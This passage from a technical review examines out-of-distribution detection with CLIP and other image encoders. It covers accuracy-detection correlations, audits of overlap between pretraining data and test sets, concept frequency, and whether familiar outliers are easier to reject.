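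In both tests, DINO, which learned from ImageNet's images without labels, beat a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet with labels. This result isolates the effect of the training method. But CIFAR's images are tiny, so the ranking may not hold for full-size photographs.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of base-size encoders, DINOv2 beat the CLIP-type models although it was trained on 142 million images, about a third as many as OpenAI's CLIP. The quantity of data cannot explain that result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data selection, though, because the training methods also differ and the base DINOv2 encoder learned to imitate a much larger DINOv2 model.

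### The source of the data and its quantity

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) made the broadest comparison of CLIP training sets in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. They tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. A later version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), raised the number of zero-shot models to 84 and added NINCO to the outlier sets. They used MCM for the zero-shot models and MSP for the rest.

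Tu and colleagues plotted each model's detection performance against its ImageNet accuracy. If the models follow a common line, anything that moves some of them off it affects detection in a way that accuracy does not capture. OpenAI's models and the LAION-trained models formed two separate lines, and accuracy and detection were strongly correlated within each group. The correlation was weaker among the ImageNet models, whether they were trained on ImageNet alone or on more data.

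The LAION-trained models were trained on between 80 million and two billion image-text pairs, but the source of the data affected the trend more than the quantity did. At equal ImageNet accuracy, OpenAI's models detected outliers better than the LAION-trained models on three of the five original outlier sets. Quantity still matters because more data can raise a model's accuracy, which moves it along the trend line between accuracy and outlier detection set by its data source.

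The gap between the lines may not come from the images and captions alone. Groups other than OpenAI trained the LAION models, so the training procedure changed along with the data source. OpenAI also selected its image-caption pairs using search queries that included WordNet entries, while LAION filtered its pairs with CLIP. OpenAI's advantage could come from better coverage of ImageNet-like concepts, different captions or more exposure to the outlier classes.

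The scoring rule may also matter. Tu and colleagues scored every zero-shot model with class names. In the size comparison above, switching to LAION-2B lowered performance on iNaturalist and SUN only when scoring used class names. The data source may therefore affect how well images match names more than it affects the image features.

The choice of image-text pairs within a source also matters. Tu and colleagues found that filtering the training data for quality improved both classification and outlier detection in CLIP models with transformer encoders.

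### When accuracy and detection come apart

Fine-tuning tests the link between accuracy and detection more directly, because it changes a given model's accuracy. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet labels generally improved its accuracy, but some of the fine-tuned models detected outliers worse than their zero-shot versions. Across the fine-tuned models, accuracy no longer clearly predicted detection. The switch from MCM to MSP scoring may account for some of this. But Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four outlier sets.

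Some of Tu and colleagues' models were fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, a subset of the full ImageNet collection, before being fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. They were no more accurate than those fine-tuned only on ImageNet-1K, but they detected outliers better on every test set. ImageNet-12K covers many classes outside ImageNet-1K, so the extra fine-tuning may have taught the models some of the outlier classes.

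Even the wording of the prompts can affect classification and outlier detection differently. Tu and colleagues usually averaged across 80 prompt templates per class. Using only five lowered CLIP's classification accuracy but improved its detection of SUN outliers.

### Are good classifiers good outlier detectors?

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known defence of the idea that a better classifier is a better detector. Open-set recognition means classifying images of known classes while rejecting images of new ones. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on some of the classes in standard datasets and used the remaining classes as outliers. Across datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95.

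They repeated the test with ImageNet classifiers of many architectures, taking outliers from the wider ImageNet collection. The correlation was 0.88 for outlier classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for distant classes. Squared for comparison with the R² values above, these are about 0.77 and 0.40. Accuracy therefore predicts detection less well for distant outliers, where CLIP's advantage has been clearest. Within the ResNet family alone, both correlations were at least 0.99.

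Their theoretical argument uses calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its actual success rate. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $f(x)$ the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

$$P(\hat y = y \mid f(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

A perfectly calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. Standard classifier training would produce perfect calibration if the network had unlimited data and reached the lowest possible loss. Vaze and colleagues infer that networks with fewer test errors should be better calibrated, and that low confidence should then be a good sign that an image belongs to a new class.

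This definition of calibration covers only images of the known classes, so a dog classifier could be perfectly calibrated on dogs and still be 99% confident that a wolf is a husky. Better accuracy also does not guarantee better calibration. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP raised both accuracy and calibration error.

Vaze and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave the small network longer training, stronger image augmentation and softened labels, which are common ways to improve a classifier. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 outlier classes, its AUROC with MSP rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. A specialised open-set method had previously reached 78.2%, more than 20 points above the ordinary classifier's original score. With similar training improvements, the specialised method reached 82.5%, slightly below the ordinary classifier. Nearly all of its apparent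 advantage had come from better general training. CLIP's reported advantage could be misleading in the same way if the networks it is compared with are poorly trained.

A larger survey found a weaker link between classifiers' accuracy and their ability to detect outliers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on outlier classes from ImageNet-21K. For each classifier, they grouped the outlier classes into 11 difficulty levels (0 to 10) by how confidently it mistook them for ID classes. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65.

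Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Correlations usually shrink when the range of accuracies is narrow, but accuracy is still a poor guide for choosing between strong classifiers. The number of parameters predicted detection less well than accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.45 at the middle level. Within the ResNets and the vision transformers, larger models tended to be better detectors, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.91. In a few other families, the larger models were worse.

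### CLIP's lead at equal accuracy

Zero-shot CLIP can beat more accurate ImageNet classifiers at detecting outliers, so ID accuracy isn't the only factor. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 classifies about 60% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 76% for a ResNet-50 trained on the labels. Galil and colleagues compared these two networks and a third ResNet-50 with semi-supervised training. CLIP was the best of the three at detecting outliers of low and medium difficulty, up to about level 6, and the worst on harder ones.

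CLIP's lower accuracy could explain why it loses on the hardest outliers, but not why it leads on the easier ones, since adjusting for accuracy would make that lead larger. The best CLIP model tested, a much larger ResNet, showed the same pattern, beating 96% of the other models on average across all difficulty levels but falling below the median at the hardest level.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Each network's difficulty levels contain different outlier classes, so most levels do not compare the networks on the same images. CLIP was also scored by its largest cosine similarity, while the classifiers were scored by MSP. When Galil and colleagues gave CLIP a softmax or a linear probe, its detection became mediocre. They take this as a sign that CLIP's combination of images and text is crucial, but it also means CLIP's lead depends on the score.

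Tu and colleagues' plots let readers compare many models at similar ImageNet accuracy. They describe zero-shot CLIP only as competitive with the other models on common tests such as iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. Their ImageNet models all used MSP, so a stronger scoring method might put some of them ahead of CLIP.

None of these studies trained a CLIP model and a vision-only model to the same ID accuracy and tested both with the same score, so there is no reliable figure for how much of CLIP's advantage would remain in such a comparison. The existing results suggest that CLIP would have little or no advantage over the best vision-only encoders. But it would probably keep its lead on far outliers over ImageNet-1K classifiers that use MSP, because it often achieves that lead with lower accuracy.

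Vaze and colleagues found one network that detected outliers much better than expected from its accuracy. It was a non-CLIP vision transformer whose pretraining data, ImageNet-21K, included the classes they used as outliers.

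## Whether the outliers were already in the pretraining data

CLIP's pretraining data may have included the outlier classes, since OpenAI's search queries very probably included their names. The same may be true of the transformer that stood out in Vaze and colleagues' tests. Whether CLIP had already "seen" the outliers depends on how "seen" is defined.

### Senses of "unseen"

A picture of a wolf can be new to a model in at least five senses.

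| What is new | What the pretraining data lacks |
|---|---|
| The exact image | this photograph |
| Anything close to the image | a cropped, resized or recoloured copy of it |
| The concept | any picture of a wolf |
| The concept with its name | any picture of a wolf with "wolf" in the caption |
| The visual style | pictures that look like this one, such as thermal images |

MNIST's handwritten digits are new to CLIP in some of these senses but not others. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining set and found almost no images that resemble MNIST's. But the set contains plenty of digitally rendered text, so it almost certainly includes the ten digits and their names. CLIP classified 88% of the MNIST images correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier working on the raw pixels.

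CLIP is also poor at detecting outliers among MNIST's handwritten digits. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) treated one class at a time as ID and all the others as outliers. Zero-shot CLIP had an average AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10's small photographs and 59.0% on MNIST. The ID digits and the outliers were in the same unfamiliar style, so the result does not show whether the low score came from CLIP's unfamiliarity with the ID digits or with the outliers.

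### The dispute over "zero-shot"

In computer vision, zero-shot learning usually means recognising categories that are absent from the training data. Radford and colleagues acknowledged this but used the term more broadly, for performance on datasets a model was not trained on. In outlier detection, a method counts as zero-shot as long as it uses no ID images. Miyai and colleagues therefore class CLIPN as zero-shot, although its developers trained an extra text encoder on about three million captioned images.

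On this view, an outlier is novel if it is missing from the user's class list, whether or not CLIP saw it in pretraining. The owner of a dog app wants it to reject wolves and doesn't care how CLIP learned to recognize them. CLIP also has the same pretrained knowledge in everyday use as in the test. Most of the non-dog photographs the app receives will show common things such as cats, cars and sofas, so common outliers are a realistic test.

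The opposing view is that a detector should catch what nobody foresaw. A self-driving car may meet an obstacle that hardly ever appears on the web, and testing a detector on houseplants and hotel rooms can't show how it would handle that obstacle. Good results on common concepts may therefore overstate the detector's worth. Radford and colleagues give this view some support. They write that CLIP avoids the problem of generalisation in the hope that, with enough varied data, nothing will be out-of-distribution. They call this "a naive assumption" and give MNIST as the counterexample.

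A practical objection to the second view is that nobody can build the test it calls for. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that tests based on unseen categories are ill-defined for web-trained models, because web data has no fixed list of categories and nobody can verify that one is missing. They add that very rare categories often matter little in real use. Their benchmark instead tests whether models can tell if an image contains a given object, using common objects that are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form.

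Most models' accuracy was 20 to 30 points lower on the hardest of these images than on ordinary ones. Part of that drop occurred because Lin and colleagues chose images in which CLIP and a second model had scored the object low or ranked another object above it. They also estimated how often comparable image-object pairs occur in the training data of 50 open models, and judged the overlap negligible for 49. Researchers can therefore check to some extent whether such pairs are absent from the training data, at least when that data is public.

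Both views can be right because they concern different questions. Exposure to the outliers during pretraining doesn't invalidate a test of whether a detector will reject the out-of-distribution images a dog app receives. But it matters a great deal when predicting how the detector will handle things that are rare on the web, or explaining why CLIP beats a network trained on ImageNet alone.

CLIP's pretraining data also included the ID classes, since OpenAI's search queries covered them. MCM depends on this, because CLIP could hardly match an image of a terrier to the word "terrier" without training on the two together. Exposure can therefore raise the scores of ID images as well as change those of outliers, and detection depends on the difference between the two sets of scores. An ImageNet classifier learns the ID classes from labelled examples, and its training data includes other classes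 only by accident, in backgrounds or mislabelled images.

### An early warning from anomaly detection

Liznerski and colleagues raised the issue of exposure early, in the related field of anomaly detection, where the ID data is usually a single "normal" class. They questioned testing a pretrained model on anomalies that may overlap in meaning with its pretraining data, so they left detectors with ImageNet-pretrained networks out of their comparison on 30 ImageNet classes. They kept CLIP, which reached an AUROC of 99.88% without any training on the task. They defended including it by citing OpenAI's audit, which had found that overlap made almost no difference to CLIP's performance.

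The defence does not answer Liznerski and colleagues' own question, which was about overlap in meaning, because OpenAI looked for copies of test images. CLIP could have trained on thousands of captioned pictures of every anomaly class without the audit finding a single copy. OpenAI also excluded the copies only when testing, so the model had still trained on them, and OpenAI measured classification accuracy, which overlap may affect differently from outlier detection. Despite their defence, Liznerski and colleagues described the reliance on pretrained models as a somewhat problematic trend.

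### How researchers look for copies

Perceptual hashing reduces each image to a short string of bits that survives small changes such as compression. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives a typical recipe:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. Keep the 64 coarsest patterns.
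4. Record a 1 for each pattern whose coefficient is above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Two images count as duplicates if their hashes $h_i$ and $h_j$ differ in at most two of the 64 positions:

$$d_{\mathrm H}(h_i,h_j)=\sum_{b=1}^{64}\mathbf 1[h_{i,b}\neq h_{j,b}]\le 2.$$

If the hash bits of unrelated images were random, two such hashes would differ in about 32 positions. But *MONET* (2026), which describes removing duplicates from a large image collection, reports that flips, crops and colour shifts can push the hashes of two copies as far apart as those of unrelated images. No threshold then reliably separates copies from unrelated images.

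An embedding search compares feature vectors instead of hashes. The auditor runs the pretraining and test images through an image encoder and finds the pretraining vectors closest to each test vector. A pair counts as a match if its cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. This can catch copies that hashing misses, but the results depend heavily on the encoder.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) compared CLIP's encoder with one trained specifically to recognise edited copies. The specialised encoder found 80% of the copies and CLIP's found 2% when each threshold was set so that 90% of the reported matches were real. CLIP probably did worse because it learns to match images with descriptions, so it places different photographs of similar scenes close together. Only a very high similarity threshold excludes these, and most edited copies fall below it.

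People still have to check the matches that a copy detector flags. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports an audit in which a specialised copy detector flagged 1,195 candidate pairs. Manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping images among the 25,417 test images.

Caption search looks for concepts rather than copied images. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) indexed captions by the nouns they contain. For a concept of several words, they kept only the captions containing every word. They then ran an image-tagging model to find pictures that show the concept, regardless of their captions. Each search gave a count, and the image-text pairs found by both gave a third.

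The caption search and the image search produce different errors. In a caption, "crane" may refer to a bird or a machine, and a caption about a knife on a table contains both words of "table knife". The tagging model can miss or misidentify objects. Requiring both the word and the object removes many of these errors, but it also discards pictures that show a concept their captions don't name. An encoder can still learn what foxgloves look like from a photograph of one captioned "my garden in June".

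### How much overlap the audits found

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI checked 35 test datasets for overlap with CLIP's pretraining data. They used a purpose-built duplicate detector, inspected the matches and set a separate threshold for each dataset. They found no overlap in nine datasets. Across all 35, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. The highest was 21.5%, on Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken. Its images come from a Flickr collection that also supplied part of CLIP's pretraining data.

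"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" compared CLIP's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no match in the pretraining data. The difference rarely exceeded 0.1 percentage points. The largest was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. On Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photo was taken, the difference was only 0.2 points, and the captions of the matching images often did not mention the location.

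Radford and colleagues acknowledge some of the method's weaknesses. They could not check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. Images with a match may also be easier or harder than the rest. In a video dataset, for example, many of the "duplicates" were black transition frames. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly calls the analysis not rigorous because it treats overlapping images as if they were otherwise like the rest of the test set.

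LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-text pairs, is open to audit by outside researchers. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used perceptual hashing to check it for overlap with test sets. The ten published overlap rates run from 0.02% for CIFAR-100 to 5.15% for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of line drawings, though later work summarizes them as 1% to 5%. Some of the ImageNet-Sketch matches were false, because hashing confuses different pictures that have uniform backgrounds.

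Cherti and colleagues concluded that the duplicates were unlikely to affect results. Removing them changed the accuracy of a large OpenCLIP model by 0.11 points on ImageNet-R, which has art and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and by 0.02 points on ImageNet-Sketch. But that model was trained on LAION-2B, a separately collected set more than five times as large as the one they searched for duplicates. Their search missed any test images with copies only in LAION-2B, so it probably understates the overlap for that model.

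Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION-400M with CLIP embeddings. They counted an image pair as identical if its cosine similarity was at least 0.98 and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. The next table compares the two audits' rates for datasets that matter in outlier detection.

| Dataset | Use in outlier detection | Hashing | Embeddings |
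|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | usual ID set, and source of some outlier sets | 1.02% | 4.64% |
| OpenImages | source of OpenImage-O | not reported | 10.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | ID set or outliers | 0.03% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | ID set or outliers | 0.02% | not reported |

The higher rate for ImageNet in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that hashing missed most of the copies, because many of the nearly identical pairs are different photographs of the same person or object. The embedding search also misses many real copies. Ramos and colleagues tested it on altered images from Flickr30k, a set of about 32,000 photographs, and the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the altered copies.

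The number of false matches is also hard to judge. In the Flickr30k test, at most about two in ten million pairs of unrelated images passed the threshold. A search of LAION-400M compares each test image with 407 million others, so at that rate it would return about 85 false matches per image. The true rate must be far lower, since most ImageNet images had no match, but the Flickr30k test can't show how many of the reported matches are real.

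CIFAR-100 shows how much overlap estimates depend on the detection method. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) reports that OpenAI's audit found a 5% overlap for CIFAR-100, about 250 times the rate that hashing found for LAION-400M. The two pretraining sets differ, but much of the gap probably comes from false matches. Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the CIFAR-100 duplicates in OpenAI's audit were only similar-looking small birds and planes.

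### What copies do to the results

Ramos and colleagues also tested a LAION-trained OpenCLIP model on the ImageNet validation images. It correctly classified 54.2% of the whole set, 60.2% of the 271 images with an identical copy in LAION, and 67.7% of the 2,281 with a nearly identical one. They conclude that the model benefits from having seen these images. But images with copies online may be clearer or more typical pictures of their class. If memory of particular images were the main cause, accuracy should be highest for images with identical copies, but it was higher for those with near-copies.

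Vision-only networks can also be tested on images they saw in training. Ramos and colleagues found that 789 ImageNet validation images also occur in the training set, 778 of them with a different label. A ResNet-50 classified only 29% of those 778 correctly, compared with 83% of a random sample. This fits the suspicion that mislabelled training images can teach a supervised network to accept outliers like those in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

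No audit has measured the effect of copies on outlier detection, but simple arithmetic limits how large it can be. Let $q$ be the share of outliers that have a copy in the pretraining data. Let $F_c$ be the share of these that the detector accepts as ID, and $F_n$ the share of the remaining outliers that it accepts. The measured FPR95 is then

$$F = qF_c + (1-q)F_n.$$

Copies lower the measured FPR95 most if the detector rejects every copied outlier, so that $F_c = 0$ and $F_n = F/(1-q)$. The CLIP-type models in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests had an average FPR95 of 44.9% on OpenImage-O. If 10.67% of those outliers had copies, the FPR95 on the rest would be at most 50.3%, or 5.4 points higher. If 2% had copies, it would be at most 0.9 points higher. Copies at the reported rates therefore can't explain gaps of 20 points between detectors. Explaining those gaps would take many more copies than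 the audits found, or exposure to the concepts themselves.

### Outlier sets that nobody has checked

The audits focus on classification and captioning datasets and leave out most of the usual outlier sets. Neither LAION-400M audit gives a rate for iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, NINCO, Species, SSB-hard or ImageNet-O.

OpenAI's audit included SUN and Textures because Radford and colleagues also used them to test classification. *Multimodal CLIP Inference* reports that the audit found no overlap on Textures that significantly improved CLIP's accuracy. The audit did not include iNaturalist, Places, or NINCO, which did not exist yet.

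For some other outlier sets, the parent collection's overlap with pretraining data gives a rough indication of their own. OpenImage-O takes its images from OpenImages, which had the highest overlap in Ramos and colleagues' audit. At ImageNet's average rates, between 7 and 30 of the 655 outliers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* would have a match in LAION-400M. Roughly the same rates apply to tests that split the ImageNet classes into ID and outlier halves, where the overlap affects both halves.

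The missing audits matter most for iNaturalist, where CLIP's far-outlier results are often quoted. The dataset's photographs come from a public website, so a web-scale pretraining set could easily include copies. An audit of LAION would settle whether the open models were trained on them, but not whether OpenAI's were.

### How common the concepts are

Even an outlier set without a single copy can consist entirely of familiar concepts. Udandarao and colleagues' caption and image searches are the best-known attempt to measure this kind of exposure. They counted 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets in five pretraining sets, including LAION-400M. They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models on each concept, and found that accuracy grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number $f$ of matching image-text pairs:

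$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f.$$

Going from 100 to 1,000 pretraining examples of a concept adds about as much accuracy as going from 100,000 to a million. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results largely reflect the presence of the test concepts in its pretraining data, and that "zero-shot" is the wrong word for them.

Such a correlation could have other causes. Common concepts might be easier to recognise, or they might come with more images that resemble the test images. To check the second possibility, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, and the trend persisted. It also appeared with entirely synthetic training data.

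Most concepts were rare in each pretraining set, and the rare concepts were largely the same across sets. The same concepts are therefore probably rare in OpenAI's unpublished data. Results on Let It Wag!, a test set of rare concepts, support this, since models trained on closed datasets did much worse on it, as did those trained on open ones.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends the idea from single concepts to combinations. It examines test images whose objects each occur in the pretraining data but never together. The frequency of each object in that data still predicts how well CLIP handles the new combination.

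*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how much more often two concepts $x$ and $y$ share a caption than chance would predict, using their pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The experiment used synthetic images that pair an ImageNet object with other things. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M rose with the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the concepts in the image. The correlation was 0.99, and accuracy differed by 18 points between the lowest and highest PMI. CLIP can therefore be less accurate on a common object when it appears with things it rarely accompanies in the pretraining data. Similarly, a wolf in a kitchen may be less like the pretraining data than a wolf in the snow, and counting wolf images would not reveal the difference.

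Researchers have made little use of these counts in outlier detection so far. Udandarao and colleagues' concepts include the class names of SUN and Textures, but not those of iNaturalist, Places or NINCO. They also measured how well CLIP names a concept, and MCM doesn't require CLIP to name outliers. Their trend therefore doesn't show whether outliers that are common in the pretraining data are easier to reject.

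### When test images stop being new

Familiar visual styles raise a similar problem for robustness tests, which keep the classes the same but change how the images look. ImageNet-C, for example, adds blur, noise, fog or compression artefacts to ImageNet images. These distortions were unfamiliar to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that they are familiar to web-trained models, because the web is full of blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures. CLIP's strong results on such tests may therefore reflect a smaller difference between its training images and the test images rather than a better ability to generalise.

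Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with geometric shapes, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. They support the claim of novelty in three ways. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions easily turned up similar images. Models also found LAION-C harder than ImageNet-C. Finally, LAION-C was further from LAION by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of two sets of image features:

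$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is reasonable evidence that LAION-C is less typical of web images, but FID compares whole collections, so it can't show that a particular distortion is absent from LAION. The difficulty of LAION-C is weaker evidence, because its designers tuned the strongest distortions until people or a vision transformer could only guess. An image can be hard to classify because the distortion has destroyed the information in it, whether or not that distortion appeared in the model's training data.

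The case against ImageNet-C applies to outlier detection only by analogy, because distorting an image doesn't change its class, whereas an outlier belongs to a new one. It does show that a test can lose its novelty when the pretraining data changes, even if the test images stay the same. Textures and iNaturalist may have lost their novelty this way as pretraining moved from ImageNet to web data. But LAION-C also gives a reason to doubt that exposure explains everything, because the best models matched or beat the best human observers on its distortions, which were probably absent from their training data.

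## Whether familiar outliers are easier or harder to reject

Overlap audits and concept counts can suggest that a model was trained on the outliers, but they can't show whether that exposure helps the model reject them. Exposure could make rejection easier or harder, depending on where the encoder places the outliers relative to the ID classes.

Pretraining with labels tends to pack the images of each class closely together. If wolves are one of the pretraining classes, wolf photographs form their own cluster, and a dog app can reject the whole cluster. Self-supervised pretraining produces general-purpose features and doesn't pull all wolf photographs together, so some may end up among the husky photographs. CLIP probably falls in between, since captions often name the object in a picture but also describe places, styles and events.

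A linear probe with two ID classes shows why the spread matters. Write $g$ for the difference between its two logits. The MSP score is then

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|g|}},$$

so a detector with a threshold of 0.95 accepts an image as ID when $|g|$ exceeds $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. Suppose that $g$ follows a bell curve across the images of one outlier class. The average and standard deviation of $g$ determine how many of the images the detector accepts.

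| Position of the outlier class | Average of $g$ | Standard deviation | Accepted as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, between the ID classes | 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Scattered, centred between the ID classes | 0 | 3 | 33% |
| Compact, inside one ID class | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Scattered, centred inside one ID class | 5 | 3 | 76% |

Outliers centred between the ID classes are much harder to reject when they are scattered, but forming a compact cluster doesn't make outliers easier to reject if the cluster lies inside an ID class's region.

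Pretraining can teach an encoder to recognise a class without making the resulting detector reject it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained to recognise ImageNet-21K's classes labelled 92% of Galápagos fur seal images "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". But they also found that a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and scored by Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of the fur seals as ID.

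Pretraining exposure also differs from outlier exposure, a method that trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the ID classes when given examples marked as outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that this helped a small CIFAR-10 network on most tests with new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outlier examples. CLIP's pretraining never marks an image as an outlier, so any benefit has to come indirectly, through the features.

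### A direct test of familiar outliers

Miyai and colleagues studied this question in 2023 with encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so they knew which classes the encoders had seen. They compared supervised and self-supervised versions of a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S). They froze each encoder, trained a linear probe on a smaller in-distribution dataset and scored test images with maximum softmax probability (MSP).

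The familiar outliers came from two sets of ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O. These are validation and test images, so the encoders had trained on the same classes but not the same photographs. The researchers removed classes that overlapped with the ID set. The unfamiliar outliers were low-resolution images, including CIFAR-100 and the scene collection iSUN. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the AUROC values were as follows.

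| Encoder | Pretraining | ID accuracy | iSUN, unfamiliar | CIFAR-100, unfamiliar | ImageNet-30, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 90.73% | 88.50% | 88.31% | 95.77% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL, no labels | 92.15% | 87.57% | 86.64% | 86.02% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV, no labels | 91.93% | 86.47% | 84.98% | 81.05% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2, no labels | 90.42% | 87.20% | 84.84% | 69.39% |
| ViT-S | labels | 92.52% | 92.43% | 90.67% | 98.16% |
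| ViT-S | iBOT, no labels | 93.75% | 90.03% | 87.49% | 80.68% |
| ViT-S | DINO, no labels | 92.29% | 86.60% | 86.11% | 80.00% |

The encoders have similar ID accuracy and differ only moderately on the unfamiliar outliers, but on the familiar ones the supervised ResNet-50 beats MoCo v2 by 26 points. The supervised encoders do better on familiar outliers than on unfamiliar ones, while most of the self-supervised encoders do clearly worse.

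The gap is even wider with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. MoCo v2's AUROC on ImageNet-30 was 49.2%, no better than guessing. The iBOT encoder classified the ID images more accurately than its supervised counterpart (78.5% against 75.7%) but was far worse at rejecting ImageNet-30, with an AUROC of 55.5% against 89.5%. This is contrary to the general trend Vaze and colleagues reported, that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting outliers.

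Miyai and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that pretraining with labels groups the familiar outliers into compact clusters outside the ID classes' boundaries, while self-supervised pretraining leaves them scattered, so some fall inside those boundaries. They illustrate this with a diagram but report no measurement of how tightly the outliers cluster.

### Blurry images and sharp ones

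Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels wide, which made them blurry. The unfamiliar outliers are also enlarged 32-pixel images and are equally blurry, but the familiar outliers, which come from ImageNet, are sharp. Familiar and unfamiliar outliers therefore differ in sharpness as well as in exposure, and a detector might separate the ImageNet photographs from the ID images by sharpness alone.

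Two other ID sets, Caltech-101 (everyday objects) and Food-101 (dishes), contain larger photographs, so sharpness no longer sets the ImageNet outliers apart. Instead, the iSUN images now stand out because they are blurry. The table shows how many AUROC points each ResNet-50 gained or lost when the outliers changed from iSUN to ImageNet photographs.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 as ID | Caltech-101 as ID | Food-101 as ID |
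|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | +7.3 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| BYOL | −1.6 | −3.1 | −8.2 |
| SwAV | −5.4 | −6.3 | −7.6 |
| MoCo v2 | −17.8 | −11.0 | −21.5 |

The supervised encoder rejects familiar outliers more easily than unfamiliar ones only when the ID images are blurry, so image quality may explain that part of the result. But it does better on this comparison than the self-supervised encoders in every column. Blur affects all four encoders, so the supervised encoder's consistent lead suggests that labels do help with familiar outliers.

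In a comparison in the appendix, all the outlier images are sharp. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Miyai and colleagues also tested plants from iNaturalist and scenes from SUN, in versions chosen to exclude ImageNet-1K's classes. The supervised ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 95.8% on the familiar classes, 87.3% on the plants and 89.9% on the scenes. SwAV did worse on the familiar classes (81.1%) than on the plants (87.5%) or the scenes (88.7%). MoCo v2 was also worse on the familiar classes, by 4 to 9 points, and BYOL showed no clear difference.

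This is the study's best evidence that exposure can help detection when labels are available and hurt it when they are not. The evidence is imperfect because plants and scenes differ from ImageNet-30's objects in how closely they resemble CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

### Nearest neighbours and the weakness of the probe

The nearest-neighbour score almost removed the problem when applied directly to the ImageNet-pretrained encoders. With CIFAR-10 as ID and ImageNet-30 as outliers, it reached an AUROC of at least 99.99% for every encoder, including MoCo v2.

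Blur probably explains much of that near-perfect result. When the outliers were CIFAR-100 images, which are as blurry as the ID images, the same score reached only 77% to 84% on the four ResNet-50s, lower than MSP. CIFAR-100 is also closer in content to CIFAR-10 than ImageNet-30 is, so blur may not be the whole explanation.

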